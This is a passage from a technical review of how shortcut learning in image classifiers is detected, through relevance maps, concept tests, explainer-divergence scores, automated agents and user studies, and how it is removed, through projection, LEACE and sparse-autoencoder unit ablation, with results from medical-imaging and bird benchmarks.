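The networks estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or recognised ten breeds of dog. For each defective network, Adebayo and colleagues added one cue to the training images of a single class. The cue was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a striped pattern or a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to hand X-rays of children before puberty.

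To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they took images that it placed in other classes, added the cue and counted how many switched:

spurious score = P(prediction with the cue = the cue's class | prediction without the cue = another class)

A network counted as defective if it scored above 0.85, while a normal network had to score below 0.1 for every cue and every class. Adding the tag to 1,000 hand X-rays that a defective network had placed in other classes would therefore move more than 850 of them to the pre-puberty class. This is good evidence that the network relies on the tag, but only someone who already knows the cue can calculate the score.

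### What relevance maps show

Adebayo and colleagues first tested four kinds of relevance map, all based on how strongly the class score responds to each pixel. They compared maps using an index of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. Three measures describe how useful the maps are:

- **Known-cue detection** compares the defective network's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. High values are good.
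- **Cause for concern** compares the maps that the defective and normal networks give for an image without the cue. High values are bad, because the defective network then looks normal.
- **False alarm** compares the two networks' maps for an image with the cue. High values are bad, because the normal network then looks defective.

A variant of the last measure compares the normal network's map with the ideal map of the cue. The table shows the results for the tag. The first figure in each cell is the range for three methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients), and the second is for Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network.

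| Measure | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | 0.65–0.67; 0.81 | 0.47–0.51; 0.76 | 0.71–0.79; 0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39; 0.75 | 0.32–0.35; 0.66 | 0.39–0.42; 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55; 0.68 | 0.45–0.47; 0.69 | 0.59–0.68; 0.73 |
| Normal network's map against the cue | 0.46–0.56; 0.61 | 0.41–0.48; 0.63 | 0.73–0.77; 0.81 |

When an image contained the tag, the maps of the defective networks highlighted it, but the maps of normal networks often did too. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the defective one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. Guided Backpropagation was best at highlighting a known tag but was also the most prone to false alarms.

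The blur was much harder to detect. Known-cue detection was only 0.13 to 0.35 across all methods and tasks, even when the image contained the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag, but the evidence is less clear than they suggest. On their scale, most of the values mean only weak similarity, so the two networks' maps did look different even without a tag. But a developer usually has no normal network for comparison, and a map of an image without a tag can't point to the tag. The conclusion is reasonable for that situation, but too pessimistic for a developer who also looks at images that contain the tag.

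### Concept tests

For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the regions that doctors use to judge bone age, such as the finger joints and the wrist. Adebayo and colleagues used these regions as the medical concepts for TCAV and added the planted cues as further concepts. They then tested whether the TCAV scores were distributed differently in defective and normal networks.

TCAV's scores exposed the defective networks when the tag or the stripe was one of the concepts tested. TCAV did not detect the blur, even when blur was one of the concepts. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the relevance maps, but the size of this advantage is unclear because the two types of explanation needed different statistical measures.

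When the test used only the medical concepts, it found no significant difference between defective and normal networks. The scores may still have differed, but a user would have had no obvious reason to suspect a problem. A network that relies on the tag can still respond normally to finger joints.

Automatic concept discovery could in principle fill this gap. One such method, ACE, cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into concepts, so it can find a cue as a separate concept only if the segmentation isolates it. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

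They also tested influence functions, which rank the training images by how much each one affects the prediction for a given test image. When the test image had a tag, tagged training images filled the top of the ranking, but users could see this only if they chose a tagged test image. The share of top-ranked images from the same class as the test image, a common quality check, was higher in the defective networks, so it could give a user false confidence.

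### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend dog-breed networks for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About a quarter were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and about half had little or no familiarity with the field. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the predictions, and only some received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

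| Explanation | Normal, no hint | Defective, no hint | Normal, hint | Defective, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only TCAV led participants to reject the defective network, and only when they had a hint, with a median of 2. This fits the results above, since someone who knows about a tag can look up its score if the tag is on the list of concepts.

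Even without a hint, all three explanations lowered the defective network's median rating from 4 to 3, and SmoothGrad and TCAV did so without lowering the normal network's. With TCAV, the hint lowered both networks' medians by one point, which left the gap between them at one point but took the defective network below the middle of the scale. Some of the "rejection" may therefore reflect general suspicion rather than better detection, although medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

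The ratings measure how willing people are to recommend a network, and comparing them with the control group's shows whether an explanation changed that. They don't show whether anyone noticed the cue. A participant might see the tag and consider it harmless, or give a low rating because the map looks messy. Participants' written reasons for their ratings are better evidence of whether they noticed the cue than the median ratings are. Developers who know the data well might also be better at noticing it than this mixed group.

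### Information that a person may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often do contain evidence of a shortcut, but in a form that people can't see. They replaced the human user with a second classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a defective or a normal network. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 50% is no better than chance.

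The idea comes from information theory. For a perfect classifier, given equal numbers of both types of explanation,

average loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different the two sets of explanations are, in bits. If the sets are identical, D is 0 and the classifier can only guess. If they never overlap, D is 1 and it is always right. Real classifiers are imperfect, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead of estimating D.

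They used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the cue. For each cue, they trained 100 defective and 100 normal networks. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

| Dataset and cue | Relevance maps | Influential images | Extracted concepts |
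|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

All scores were above 50%, and concepts did worst in five of the six tests. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a short list of concept predictions holds less information than a whole map.

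Most surprisingly, the relevance maps for 3dshapes identified the defective networks with at least 98% accuracy even when the images lacked the cue and came from classes that never had it in training. These maps showed no obvious sign that a person could use. Relevance maps can therefore contain evidence of an unknown shortcut. This is consistent with the user study, which examined what people conclude from explanations.

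Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures. In a test with artificial explanations, the cause-for-concern value was nearly the same for a perfect set of relevance maps (0.991) as for maps of pure noise (0.996).

However, their own classifier learned from explanations of 70 networks that all had the same shortcut and were correctly labelled as defective. Someone who could build that training set would already know the cue. The result shows that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but not how to extract it from a single network with an unfamiliar defect. The classifier may also have detected other effects of training on altered images, in addition to reliance on the shortcut.

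### Relevance maps for chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner were more optimistic about some methods in *Right for the Wrong Reason* (MICCAI 2023). They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert images, adding a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area to between 0% and 100% of the positive training images. The test images had the same cue in the same proportion. AUC rose as the cue became more common and was almost perfect at 100%.

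To score an explanation, Sun and colleagues used only images for which the cue changed the prediction:

confounder sensitivity = (cue pixels among the top 10% of highlighted pixels) / (all cue pixels)

They also measured how much the map changed when they added or removed the cue. SHAP and Attri-Net performed best. SHAP estimates the influence of image regions by hiding them in different combinations. Attri-Net is a classifier with built-in explanations. It draws a map of the evidence for each disease and then predicts the disease from that map.

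SHAP detected the tag very well but did poorly on the bright lines, which only Attri-Net showed in a way that people could interpret. Guided Backpropagation scored similarly whether or not the network relied on the cue, which is consistent with the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found.

Sun and colleagues describe the shortcut as unknown, but they needed its exact location to calculate the score. The score also ignores anything else the map highlights. If a tag covers 1% of an image, a map can earn a perfect score even if 90% of the highlighted area lies elsewhere. The study shows that good methods mark a cue when it is in the image and has changed the prediction. It doesn't show whether a doctor would spot the cue, and Sun and colleagues call experiments with people the ultimate test.

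### Discovered concepts and automated agents

Some newer methods search for the cue themselves. They differ in how much they know about it in advance.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, split a layer's activations into a small set of concepts and rank them without labels for the spurious feature. For each misclassified image, they nudge the activations a in the direction that reduces the error:

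a′ = a − d · ∇loss(a)

where d is the step size. They then check which concepts appear or disappear. If the network misses a waterbird on land, the nudge should add "water". If it mistakes a landbird on a lake for a waterbird, the nudge should remove "water". A concept's score is the average of how consistently it appears in the first type of error and disappears in the second.

On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. On CelebA, the correlation with gender was only 0.16 for flagged concepts and 0.12 for others. The ranking doesn't use the cue, but Vitry and colleagues chose the threshold for flagging a concept, 0.55, by checking scores against known cues. In networks trained on coloured digits without a spurious correlation, they report only that no concept scored above 0.7, so the lower threshold could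 still produce false alarms. The method also needs misclassified images, and a person has to recognise the concept from example patches.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* used AI agents to recognize shortcuts in a chest X-ray experiment. Each agent saw only 120 of a sparse autoencoder's 12,288 units, those most strongly associated with pneumothorax, with the active areas highlighted on five X-rays per unit. An agent that was told nothing about drains marked 38 units as clearly spurious, including 18 of the 24 selected by an agent that was looking for tubes. It also flagged units for electrode leads, printed text and image borders.

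This agent was only partly blind, because its instructions named shortcut learning as the topic of the study and listed medical devices among the possible spurious cues. The preselection had also removed most of the irrelevant units. Because the researchers chose units by their association with the label, the agent's verdict shows which cues a classifier could exploit, but not which ones it uses.

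In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) tested reliance more directly. Their agent guesses what a network depends on, generates or edits images to test the guess, and observes the network's scores. It then predicts the scores for new images with and without the suspected feature. If the predictions fail, it revises the guess and repeats the process, for up to ten rounds.

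The researchers built 130 test models, each of which lowered its score for an object when a chosen attribute was missing, such as a beach behind a bird. Without being told the attribute, the agent produced descriptions that predicted the models' behaviour better than those from agents that didn't revise their conclusions. It did less well on unusual attributes, such as an apron detector that gave higher scores when the wearer was a man, probably because of associations the language model behind it had already learned.

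All these models had a planted dependence, so the benchmark doesn't show how often the agent would report a shortcut in a network that has none. Bolaños and colleagues did include an audio classifier that had not learned the planted shortcut, but one case is weak evidence about the rate of false alarms.

Li and colleagues also built ten models with two attributes each. When a model needed both, the agent found both in 80% of cases. When either one was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding the first. This is a serious weakness for finding shortcuts. If a melanoma classifier responds to either a suspicious lesion or a ruler, an agent that finds the lesion first might stop there and miss the ruler. The agent used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a current model may search more thoroughly.

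The agent also examined real networks with no planted cue. It reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classrooms and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. *UNBOX* (2026) also describes a classifier's cues in words, using only its output probabilities. It found that general typing scenes were enough for the classifier to predict ImageNet's "space bar" class, whether or not the key was visible. These searches are not given the cue in advance, but without a full list of the network's shortcuts, nobody can tell how many they missed.

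### Recognising that a concept is irrelevant

Even a clear explanation helps only if the user notices the problem it reveals. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people the decisions of a simulated AI that judged whether a person near a railway was in danger. Each decision appeared beside five images that supposedly activated the AI in the same way. If all five had the same background as the original image, the AI was apparently using the background.

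An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean that the AI would fail on other images. They still rated the AI about equally whether the background stayed the same (55.0 out of 100) or varied (53.6). Of the participants, 40 showed no clear preference, 14 preferred the same background and 5 preferred a varied one. Relevant features did affect their ratings, which were 60.1 when the person's distance from the tracks stayed the same and 48.5 when it varied.

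As in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, we can't tell from a rating whether someone missed the repeated background or saw it and didn't mind. Either way, the shortcut would go uncorrected. A background repeated across whole scenes is also harder to notice than an isolated tag, and the participants were not developers looking for faults. But the result suggests that showing people the right concept isn't enough for them to catch a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues similarly found that a general impression of a network rarely led people to reject it. In the study of error slices by Johnson and colleagues, people had to state a specific hypothesis, and only about half of the hypotheses were correct.

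Asking people to predict a classifier's decisions tests their understanding more directly than asking for a rating. In experiments described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants studied explanations and then predicted the classifier's decisions without them. Uninformative explanations led to worse predictions than no explanation.

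## Can a shortcut be removed from a trained network without retraining it?

Retraining a network to stop using a shortcut requires better images, which may not be available. The alternative is to keep the network's weights and change its activations while it processes an image. In a concept bottleneck model, deleting the concept for the shortcut can be enough. An ordinary network has no labelled concepts to delete. If the shortcut is a ruler photographed beside a lesion, removing it means removing a direction or a set of units that represents the ruler, and these may also carry information about the lesion.

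### Projecting out a direction

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), which removes a single direction from a layer. It needs a CAV for the artifact, v, scaled to length 1, and a reference point z, usually the average activation of images without the artifact. An activation h then becomes

h′ = h − [v · (h − z)] v

The dot product measures how far h lies from the reference point in the artifact's direction, and the formula subtracts that amount. Afterwards every image has the same component along v, so the later layers can't use this direction to detect a ruler.

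Suppose a layer has two units. A core feature of melanoma has the direction (1, 0), the ruler has the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), and z is the origin. A lesion with a core strength of 2 and no ruler has the activation (2, 0). Its dot product with v is 1.2, so the correction subtracts 1.2v = (0.72, 0.96) and leaves (1.28, −0.96). Adding a ruler of strength 3 changes the activation to (3.8, 2.4). The dot product is now 4.2, and the correction again leaves (1.28, −0.96).

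The ruler no longer makes any difference, but the core reading has fallen from 2 to 1.28, even for the image that never had a ruler. The size of this collateral damage depends on the angle between the two directions, and at right angles there would be none. Moving z to the average of the clean images would preserve the average core reading, but the differences between images would still shrink by 36%. The information is still there in this example, because a retrained last layer could scale it back up, but the existing layers were trained on the old scale.

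P-ClArC therefore assumes that the direction of every other concept is at right angles to the artifact's. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a network that distinguished two kinds of computer-generated bird and had learned to answer "class 1" whenever the picture contained a green box. Pictures without the box had widely varying readings along the box's direction, whereas the assumption implies that their readings would all be the same. Ordinary birds of class 1 had high readings. Projecting out the direction reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 98.8% to 40.1%.

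This overlap is unsurprising because the network had learned to treat the box as evidence for class 1. The more a network relies on a cue, the closer the cue's direction may lie to the class's own features. In a skin classifier, the direction for bright reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis.

With several artifacts, the correction removes the whole subspace that their CAVs span. If the CAVs are the columns of a matrix V,

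h′ = h − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(h − z)

This damage can add up when several shortcuts are removed. Bareeva and colleagues trained another network on ten classes of bird and added ten kinds of background object to pictures of one class. Projecting out all ten objects reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 93.3% to 3.6%, which is worse than guessing.

### Estimating the direction more accurately

Some of the damage comes from projecting out the wrong direction. The usual CAV is the weight vector of a linear classifier. It is good for separating images with and without a concept, but may not point in the direction the concept moves the activations. For example, one unit might respond to both rulers and brightness, and another only to brightness. The best ruler detector subtracts the second unit from the first to cancel the brightness, so its weights point along (1, −1). Adding a ruler changes only the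 first unit, so the true direction is (1, 0). Projecting out the detector's direction would change the ruler's contribution from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) instead of removing it.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed pattern-based CAVs to avoid this problem. They measure how each unit varies with the concept label t, which is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the others:

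v ∝ sum over images x of (a(x) − average a) · (t(x) − average t)

For a yes-or-no label, this is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In the example, if images with and without rulers are equally bright on average, brightness cancels out and the result is (1, 0).

To test the method, the researchers added timestamps to skin images and extra brightness to hand X-rays, and recorded how the activations changed. The pattern-based CAVs matched the real change more closely than the classifier weights did in every convolutional layer, but the classifier weights were better at separating altered images from unaltered ones. Classifier weights are therefore more useful for finding affected images, and pattern-based CAVs for correcting the network.

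If rulers appear mostly beside melanomas, images with rulers also contain more melanoma features on average, so a CAV computed as a difference of averages includes those features too. Bareeva and colleagues avoided this by comparing copies of the same image with and without the artifact. The table shows the average cosine similarity between each CAV and the real change in activations, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

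| CAV and images used to fit it | Green box, bird pictures | Reflection, skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern, matched copies | 0.824 | 0.617 |
| Pattern, ordinary images | 0.563 | 0.469 |
| Classifier weights, matched copies | 0.101 | 0.343 |
| Classifier weights, ordinary images | 0.042 | 0.328 |

Even the best direction for reflections has a similarity of only 0.617, so projecting it out leaves about 79% of the length of a typical change. Part of this remainder is probably specific to each image, such as whatever the reflection covers, so no single direction could remove it.

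When matched copies aren't available, an editor can estimate the core and spurious directions together. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) fits one direction to predict the spurious feature and another to predict the label, and requires the two to be at right angles. This keeps the spurious direction from including core features just because they occur alongside the spurious feature. But if the true directions overlap, as in the two-unit example, the method will get at least one wrong. Bareeva and colleagues' results suggest this overlap is common.

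### Erasing a concept with LEACE

Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, takes into account how the activations vary as well as where the concept points. *LEACE* (2023) derives it as the smallest change, in average squared distance, that removes all covariance between the activations and a concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it as

h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

where μ is the average activation and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. Reading from right to left, the formula subtracts the average and rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction (whitening). P then picks out the part that varies with the concept. Finally, Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from h. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that plain projection is the special case in which the activations already have an average of zero and vary equally in every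 direction.

Whitening can keep the removal of a shortcut from damaging other features. Suppose that, in the two-unit example, core strength and ruler strength vary independently across the images used to fit LEACE. Whitening then puts their directions at right angles, so LEACE replaces the ruler strength with its average and leaves the core strength of 2 intact. If rulers and melanoma features occur together, LEACE also removes the part of the core strength that a linear model could predict from the ruler. It is therefore better to fit LEACE on balanced images, in which rulers are unrelated to the diagnosis. Another option is SPLINCE, a variant that *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes as removing the covariance with the concept while preserving the covariance with the task label.

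LEACE guarantees "linear guardedness", which means that no linear model can predict the concept from the edited activations with a lower average loss than a constant guess. This is a narrower guarantee than it may seem:

- A non-linear model may still recover the concept. If a unit reads 1 or −1 for images with a ruler and 0 for all others, both groups can average zero, but the unit's size gives the ruler away. The later layers of a network are non-linear, so the guarantee covers the network's own predictions only if the edit comes just before the last linear layer.
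- A linear score can still rank images by the concept. If three-quarters of the ruler images score 1, the rest score −3 and all other images score 0, both groups average zero. The AUC for detecting a ruler is nevertheless 0.75.
- The guarantee covers the data as a whole. A ruler could raise a unit's activation for melanomas and lower it for moles, and the two effects could cancel out. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also imposes the constraint within each class.

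LEACE can be applied to a new image without knowing whether the image contains the artifact. If that label is available, a variant called Oracle LEACE can make a smaller change. It predicts the activations from the artifact label alone, subtracts that prediction, and adds back the overall average. For a yes-or-no label, this shifts the activations of images with and without rulers so that both groups have the same average.

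### Correcting only some images

Bareeva and colleagues limit collateral damage by applying the correction only to images that meet a condition. The network first processes each image normally. If the condition holds, it reruns the later layers with the projection in place. The condition can be that the network predicted a class linked to the artifact, that a separate classifier detected the artifact, or both. An expert can also decide case by case.

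They applied this to three artifacts in ISIC images: sticking plasters, skin markings and bright reflections. The table shows accuracy on clean images and on a separate test set with a reflection added to every image.

| Network and test images | No correction | Always | Linked class predicted | Artifact detected | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
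| ResNet-18, reflection | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 46.2% | 50.3% |
| VGG-16, clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| VGG-16, reflection | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 63.0% |

Correcting every image reduced clean accuracy by 16 to 34 points. The damage to EfficientNet was worse than its accuracy suggests. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is averaged here over the eight classes, fell from 82.0% to 8.5%. A network that put every lesion into the one class that made up 51.5% of the images would get about the same accuracy and F1 score.

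Conditional correction restored most of the clean accuracy, but partly because it corrected too little. With both conditions, VGG-16 gained only 7 points on images with reflections, compared with 37 when the correction was always on. Bareeva and colleagues explain that the conditions sometimes fail to trigger the correction when it is needed. They also write that conditional correction consistently beat the uncorrected networks on this test, but ResNet-18 did worse than its uncorrected version when the artifact detector was the only condition.

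Using the predicted class gave the best compromise on these images, with gains of 8 to 28 points on reflections. It did not help the network that had learned the green box, because clean pictures of class 1 birds also met the condition. The artifact detector worked much better for that network, with 97.6% accuracy on clean pictures and 97.0% on pictures with the box.

### How well projection worked on medical images

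In their 2025 study of medical images, Pahde and colleagues corrected the shortcuts they had planted: a black circle in skin images, a timestamp in endoscopy images and extra brightness in chest X-rays. They tested each network on clean images and on images that all had the artifact, whatever their class. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy.

| Correction | Skin, clean | Skin, artifact | Endoscopy, clean | Endoscopy, artifact | X-ray, clean | X-ray, artifact |
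|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 28% | 97% | 62% | 81% | 44% |
| Plain projection | 82% | 59% | 83% | 92% | 72% | 76% |
| Reactive projection | 87% | 60% | 97% | 92% | 81% | 76% |

Reactive projection eliminated the loss of accuracy on clean images and corrected images with artifacts just as well as plain projection. It probably avoided the missed corrections that Bareeva and colleagues encountered because these artifacts were easy to detect, with CAV AUCs of at least 0.98 in every layer tested. The benefit was even larger for VGG-16, whose accuracy on clean skin images fell from 85% to 42% with plain projection but only to 84% with reactive projection.

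Projection worked best on the electrocardiograms. It reduced the false-positive rate caused by the artificial signal from 43% to 2%, with no loss of accuracy on clean recordings.

On skin images with the black circle, ResNet-50 remained 27 points less accurate than on clean ones. At most part of this gap can come from the circle hiding useful parts of the picture, because fine-tuning with a penalty on the same direction reached 76% accuracy. Pahde and colleagues suggest that editing can suppress an invalid strategy but doesn't give the network a chance to learn a better one.

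Projection hardly helped vision transformers. Accuracy on images with the artifact rose from 27% to 30% for skin, 42% to 43% for endoscopy, and 25% to 32% for X-rays. CAVs in the last layer could still detect all three artifacts almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00. Detecting a cue along one direction therefore does not show that removing that direction will stop the network from using the cue. The fine-tuning penalty did no better on the transformers, which suggests that the problem was the direction or the choice of layer rather than projection itself.

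### Switching off units

An editor can also set the units that respond to a cue to zero. Doing this to the network's own units is risky because one unit often responds to several things. A sparse autoencoder may separate them better, although it never reconstructs the activations perfectly. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, therefore save the reconstruction error, change the selected units, decode the result and add the error back. When the change is to set units to zero, these steps amount to

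h′ = h − sum over removed units k of f(k) · d(k)

where f(k) is the unit's activation for this image and d(k) is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The formula resembles projection, but the unit's activation determines how much to subtract. If a unit is active only when there is a ruler, images without rulers stay the same, and the editor doesn't need a separate detector.

*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of correction with very few labels. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the activations just before a classifier's last layer. They used a small labelled set to calculate how strongly each autoencoder unit's activation correlated with the spurious feature, and switched off the top 1% of units. The last layer stayed unchanged and received the resulting reconstruction.

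In their ISIC data, half of the benign images but only 0.5% of the malignant ones contained coloured plasters, so the worst group was malignant lesions with plasters. The table compares worst-group accuracy with that of deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues' method of retraining the last layer.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Units off, 25 labels per group | Last layer retrained, 25 labels per group | Units off, 200 labels per group | Last layer retrained, 200 labels per group |
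|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

Switching off units worked best for ResNet-50 on ISIC, where 25 labels per group were as good as 200. Average accuracy also rose, from 71.6% to 83.0%, so there was no sign of serious side effects. Retraining the last layer with 25 labels per group lowered accuracy on the worst group, probably because 100 images are too few to fit so many weights.

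The results for AlexNet, an older and simpler network, were weaker. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer did better at both label counts. The autoencoder may not have separated the background from the bird as cleanly in AlexNet. Small differences in the table mean little because each group had only 100 test images, so an accuracy of 75% could easily be off by several points by chance.

The method also worked when the labels came from only one class. Using 25 benign images with plasters and 25 without, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.3% for ResNet-50 on ISIC. Using one class helps find the right units, because when all the images are benign, a unit can't correlate with plasters just by responding to benign lesions. Needing only one class is also useful in medicine, where malignant lesions with plasters may be too rare to collect.

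For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, accuracy stayed about the same until Ahsan and colleagues had switched off more than 70% of the units. They see this as evidence that the autoencoder reliably separates shortcuts from core features. But many units may have little influence on the classifier, in which case switching them off would be harmless whatever they represent.

Switching off a single unit may not be enough to remove a shortcut. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), switching off any one of eight selected units in an aircraft classifier changed no predictions, although the units marked image regions that mattered to the classifier. The network had spread its evidence over several units and locations.

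### Letting people choose the units

Ahsan and colleagues needed to know which images contained the shortcut. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced SHIFT, a method that relies on human judgement instead. The researchers applied it to a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and used gender as a shortcut. They identified the 67 autoencoder units that contributed most to the classifier's decisions, then inspected each one and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to the task, such as units that promoted words associated with women.

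This almost completely removed the classifier's dependence on gender. It worked as well as switching off the 55 units with the greatest measured effect on gender predictions, and choosing those units requires gender labels. Switching off the units provided most of the improvement. The same was true in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which applied SHIFT to the same task with different autoencoders.

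People had to inspect only 67 units, and the shortcut was obvious because a unit that responds to "she" is easy to recognise as irrelevant to someone's profession. It would be much harder to judge a unit that responds to a slight colour shift in skin images.

Later benchmarks automate SHIFT in order to compare autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025) selects the units most strongly linked to the spurious label, switches them off and calculates

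score = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

where the unbiased accuracy comes from a classifier trained without the shortcut. If removal raises accuracy from 62% to 80% and the unbiased classifier reaches 92%, the score is 0.6, so removal has closed 60% of the gap.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) found that the automated method improved biased classifiers built on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. It used another language model to filter out units that were irrelevant or hard to interpret. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, so benchmarks can skip it and still get similar results. But a benchmark that chooses units by the spurious label does not test whether a person would recognise them, and SHIFT depends on that recognition when nobody has the labels.

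How well removal works also depends on how the autoencoder was trained. In *Aligned Training* (2026), a new training method scored better than the standard one at every level of sparsity on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, the standard method was slightly better when few units were active at a time, and the new one was better when many were. *Decoding Dark Matter* reports that autoencoders specialised for one subject area reduced the dependence on gender more than a general one.

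### Which layer to correct

All of these methods require the editor to choose a layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, investigated whether a shortcut resides in one layer. They divided four types of image network into six blocks each and trained networks in which some blocks learned from data with a shortcut and the others from the same data without it. They measured how many of the extra errors caused by the shortcut depended on each block. The shortcuts were a digit in the corner of small photographs, the background in Waterbirds, and gender in CelebA.

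The blocks produce the shortcut together, and their separate contributions don't add up to the total. For the digit, letting one block learn from clean data removed at most 76% of the extra errors. When only one block learned from data with the shortcut, the network made at most 10% of the extra errors.

The researchers distinguish between encoding a spurious feature, which happened mostly in the earlier and middle blocks, and forgetting a core one, which happened mostly in the last layer. A ResNet-18 misclassified 2.1% of balanced Waterbirds images after clean training and 18.2% after training with the shortcut. When only the last layer was trained on clean data, about two-thirds of the extra errors disappeared. This fits the finding of Kirichenko and colleagues that a network often still represents the bird when its predictions follow the background. The remaining third shows the limits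 of editing near the output, because removing the background from the last layer can't restore information about the bird that earlier layers didn't pass on.

The best place to intervene also depends on the cue. In a small vision transformer, about 80% of the encoding of the corner digit occurred in the second and third blocks, and 59% of the encoding of gender in the fifth. The dataset and the type of network together explained more than 80% of the variation in where encoding occurred, so a layer that works for one classifier may work poorly for another.

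Tsoy and Konstantinov needed a version of the training data without the shortcut, which someone with only a finished network can't produce. Pahde and colleagues treat the choice of layer as a setting to tune, and warn that a poor choice can increase the overlap between the artifact and useful features. An editor can try the correction in several layers and compare the results on validation images with and without the artifact.

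## Can a classifier's prediction rule be rewritten directly?

Projection and switching off units remove a concept from a network's activations. A developer may instead want the network to keep detecting the concept but change how it affects the prediction. Suppose a classifier misses cars on snowy roads because it relies on the road surface to recognize a car. Erasing "snow" could harm classes such as "ski", and it wouldn't restore the missing road features. A more precise correction is to make the network treat a snow-covered road as a road. In a concept bottleneck model, the developer can also change how much each concept score counts toward a class without changing the scores themselves.

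### A layer as a memory

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) developed a way to replace one concept with another in networks that generate images. They treat a layer as a memory that maps keys to values. A key k is the list of activations entering the layer at one location, and the value v is what the layer's weights W produce from it, so v = Wk. Similar things in different images tend to have similar keys, so changing the value for one key should change how the network generates that thing in every image.

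To give a key k* a new value v*, Bau and colleagues look for weights W′ that satisfy W′k* = v* and otherwise disturb the stored values as little as possible. The solution is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

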